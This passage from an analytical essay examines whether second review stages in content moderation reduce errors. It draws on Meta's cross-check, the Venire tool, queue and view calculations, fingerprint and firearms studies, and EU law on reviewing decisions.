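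Meta's Global Operations team audited the lists and decided who qualified for three of the six categories, while its Legal and Partnerships teams decided who qualified for the other three. Meta pointed out that Global Operations already reported separately from public policy, but acknowledged that all teams ultimately answer to the same leadership. Shared advice may matter more than reporting lines. If two separate teams consult the same adviser on 10% of posts and follow bad advice on a third of those, they will both be wrong on more than 3% of all posts. Separate managers would not lower that figure, but letting only one team consult the adviser would.

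Separate queues keep a surge of posts from one group of users from delaying everyone else's, but reviewers in one queue may be idle while posts pile up in the other. In the simple queue model with two-minute reviews, posts wait an average of about 8.5 minutes when two reviewers share a queue and are busy 90% of the time. If each reviewer has a separate queue with half the posts, the average wait rises to 18 minutes. Reserving some capacity for each group and sharing the rest should reduce this problem. The Board suggested something similar when it asked Meta to consider reserving a minimum number of specialist reviews for posts chosen by the algorithm.

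### Reviewers who find different posts hard

Two reviewers can differ in age, nationality and employer and still misjudge the same posts. Such differences reduce shared errors only if they help one reviewer judge some of the posts that the other finds hard.

The information reviewers have often matters more than their background. In the earlier example, 20% of innocent posts were hard, and two reviewers both wrongly flagged 3.25% of all innocent posts. Suppose half of the hard posts were hard only because the reviewers didn't know the context, such as whether a slogan was a quotation. If the second reviewer gets that context and finds those posts as easy as the other 80%, the share that both wrongly flag falls to 1.75%. If both reviewers get it, the share falls to 1.66%. A platform that cannot afford to gather context for every post can get most of this benefit by gathering it only for posts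 that reach the second stage.

Matching reviewers by skill requires knowing where each of them errs. Ulery and colleagues suggest using tests to choose second examiners with complementary skills. In their results, certified examiners reached a conclusion more often than others but were not significantly more accurate, and years of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy, so certification and experience are poor substitutes for testing. A platform would have to run blind tests for each rule and language and then keep suitable reviewers free, though in a small language there may be nobody to choose from.

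### Sending some cases to a panel

A second reviewer is most useful on posts the first reviewer got wrong, so a platform can save time by predicting which posts those are. Koshy and colleagues built Venire to do this for volunteer moderators on Reddit. It learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to vote, predicts how the team would judge a new comment, and recommends some comments for a panel. Moderators cannot see how others voted until they have voted.

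The researchers simulated different ways of choosing cases. Each comment had verdicts from several people, and the majority verdict served as the reference. The simulation picked one of these verdicts at random as the first decision. If the comment went to a panel, the simulation added a second verdict, and a third if the first two disagreed.

The best method sent a panel the comments where the first decision differed most from the predicted majority, for a second review. On a large set of comments rated for toxicity, sending just over 30% of comments to a panel was nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller and more realistic set, where 34 people recruited online applied a real Reddit rule against rudeness, the method had to send about 60%.

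Choosing the comments most likely to divide the team worked less well. It revealed more disagreements than random selection did, but it didn't seem to make decisions more consistent. If a team is split almost evenly over a comment, another randomly chosen opinion is nearly as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. A platform should therefore look for first verdicts that seem to go against the team's majority, rather than for controversial comments.

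Venire's main weakness is that it treats the predicted majority as the standard, so it can make a team more consistent without making it more accurate. If most moderators misread a rule, Venire will confidently predict the wrong verdict and won't recommend a panel when a moderator makes the usual mistake. It may also recommend a panel when a moderator gets the rule right, and the panel may then outvote that moderator.

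There is no evidence yet from live use of Venire. Six moderators tried it on real comments in a test queue, and five said its predictions influenced their decision to start a panel. In earlier interviews, some moderators worried about extra work and delay, and one said a verdict after three days would come too late to matter. Meta's related system, Dynamic Multi Review, varies the number of reviews a post needs. Meta says the number depends on how widely the post is spreading and how much harm it might do. A platform could combine Venire's approach of directing extra reviews to likely errors with Meta's approach of directing them to errors that would do more harm.

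### Hiding a post during the wait

Extra reviews take time, and the platform has to either leave a post up or hide it until they finish. If it leaves up a post that violates the rules, the post harms the people who see it and anyone it depicts or targets. If it hides a post that breaks no rules, the person who posted it loses an audience.

To compare the two, suppose 100 flagged posts wait five days for review, and 70 of them break a rule. Each would eventually get 10,000 views, with new views halving every day. Suppose also that a warning screen deters half of viewers.

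| During the wait | Views of violating posts | Views that innocent posts lose |
|---|---|---|
| The post stays up | 678,000 | 0 |
| A warning screen covers it | 339,000 | 145,000 |
| The platform hides it | 0 | 291,000 |

If 90 of the 100 posts were innocent, leaving them all up would lead to 97,000 views of violating posts, while hiding them all would deprive innocent posts of 872,000 views. In either case, hiding is temporary in name only, because a post that returns after five days has lost 97% of its audience. The delay would matter more for a news report than for a family photograph that friends may look for later.

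The views vary in value and harm, so the Oversight Board linked the default to severity. It asked Meta not to delay all action on posts that might be severe violations, and to tell users when a hidden post was awaiting review. Meta agreed, saying that it already removed some extremely severe content during review and reduced the visibility of some other content, and that it would explore further options. Hiding a suspected intimate image published without consent is easy to justify, because even a few views can do lasting harm, while wrongly hiding a picture usually does much less. The argument for hiding a disputed political insult is much weaker.

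The Board also suggested using overturn rates to choose the default. If reviewers rarely reversed decisions under some rule or in some language, Meta could act sooner or more firmly on similar posts. Meta refused because it considered it unfair to base current decisions on past rates, especially if it generalised by region. It had a good point about languages, because a low overturn rate can mean that the second stage repeats the first stage's mistakes. A stricter default would then penalise the users whose posts Meta misjudges most consistently. Overturn rates would be a safer guide after a blind audit of the second stage.

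Meta also declined to publish the number of views that violating posts received because of the extra review. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether its defaults protect users or only shift the harm of errors from people who post to people who see or appear in the posts.

### What the law requires

European law regulates who reviews a case more than how often reviewers err. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide users' complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. It does not require these staff to have new information or to review the case without seeing the software's decision. A moderator who sees the software's recommendation and usually accepts it could therefore satisfy the rule while adding little protection. The rule also applies only to complaints, so a platform can still automate the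 first decision.

Article 21 sets the conditions for certifying outside bodies that settle disputes. A body must be impartial and independent of both platforms and users, including financially. It must have relevant expertise, and it may not link its members' pay to the outcome of a case. These conditions protect against conflicts of interest, but a body can still misread a post in the same way as the platform, or depend on the platform for a copy of it.

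The EU's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI, comes closer to requiring separate judgements. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. It prohibits acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rule from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

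This rule is a useful model of what a law on review stages might require, though it does not govern content moderation. It is incomplete because two people can work separately and still make the same mistake. Ulery and colleagues note that a search of a large fingerprint database returns the prints most similar to the one in question, which may increase the risk of error. A facial search similarly returns lookalikes, so both verifiers may receive a case that people find hard.

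### Should the law set a statistical test?

None of these provisions limits how often two stages may be wrong together, or requires anyone to measure it. A regulator could require large platforms to run a blind test and publish the joint error rates. The argument for doing so is that a platform can meet every existing requirement with two stages that fail on the same posts, and neither users nor regulators would know.

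Cost is the most common objection to such a test, though it may not be the most serious. If a regulator wanted 300 innocent posts and 300 violations for each of five rules in each of the EU's 24 official languages, the test would need 72,000 posts. Each post would be judged once at each of two stages and by three more people to set the reference verdict, which makes 360,000 judgements. At two minutes each, that is 12,000 hours, or about seven people working for a year. A company with thousands of moderators could afford that, though finding enough violations would add to the work. In a small language, it might struggle to find three qualified people who work at neither stage.

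Privacy is harder to deal with, because a fair sample would include intimate images, posts from private groups and posts that users have deleted, and auditors would have to look at them. When the Board asked for researchers to have access to data about cross-check, Meta agreed in principle but said it would first have to decide who qualified and how to protect users. One compromise would be to let auditors work inside the company and publish only the counts. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditors, but the company would not have to release the posts.

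The strongest objection is that the reference verdicts may themselves be contested. Scurich and Albright describe a 2023 test in which about 280 firearms examiners compared bullets. Three of the bullets came from a different gun than the one in question. For these, examiners wrongly reported a match 19% of the time, correctly ruled one out 32% of the time, and otherwise called the evidence inconclusive. The company that ran the test accepted "inconclusive" as correct, partly because it was the most common answer. The error rate was therefore 19% by the company's standard but 68% if only the true answer counted as correct. If the scoring standard can be this uncertain when the true answers are known, a regulator should expect more uncertainty with hate speech, where they are not.

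If a platform limited the test to posts on which the reference panel is unanimous, it would leave out many hard posts and make its stages look more independent than they are. A better rule would require platforms to publish separate results for unanimous and disputed posts, along with how often the panel disagreed. Until regulators have seen such figures from several platforms, a duty to publish is easier to defend than a legal limit.

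### Another stage or a better first one?

Making the first stage more accurate can also reduce errors. The table compares halving both of its error rates with adding a second stage that must agree to a removal. It uses the earlier example of 98,000 innocent posts and 2,000 violations, in which one stage wrongly flags 10% of innocent posts and misses 15% of violations.

| Arrangement | Wrongful removals | Missed violations |
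|---|---|---|
| Original single stage | 9,800 | 300 |
| Second stage, independent errors | 980 | 555 |
| Second stage, some posts harder | 3,185 | 475 |
| Better single stage | 4,900 | 150 |

For each additional violation it misses, the second stage prevents nearly ten more wrongful removals than the better single stage if the stages' errors are independent, but only about five if some posts are harder to judge than others. A platform that considers a missed violation seven times as harmful as a wrongful removal should therefore choose the second stage if errors are independent and the better first stage if difficulty varies. To choose well, it needs to measure how often both stages err on the same post.

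The two options also differ in how much reviewer time they need. If a review takes two minutes, having the second stage review 11,500 posts would take as much time as giving first reviewers about 14 more seconds for each of the 100,000 posts. Fourteen more seconds are unlikely to halve their errors. But if the platform could identify the hardest fifth of posts in advance, it could use the same time to give reviewers over a minute more for each of those.

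Adding a check makes sense when errors are careless slips. In the fingerprint retest, a blind second examiner would have removed an estimated 81% of wrong exclusions, which would be hard to achieve through training alone. When reviewers share a defect, correcting the first stage usually takes much less work than adding another. Restoring the lost exception about prisoners' conditions to Meta's instructions would have helped every reviewer at once.

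A platform that can afford to improve its first stage and add a second should usually do them in that order. In the example, halving the first stage's error rates reduces the number of flagged posts from 11,500 to 6,750, so a second stage would have 41% fewer posts to review. The platform should then measure the second stage's value again, because the mistakes that remain after better training may be more alike.
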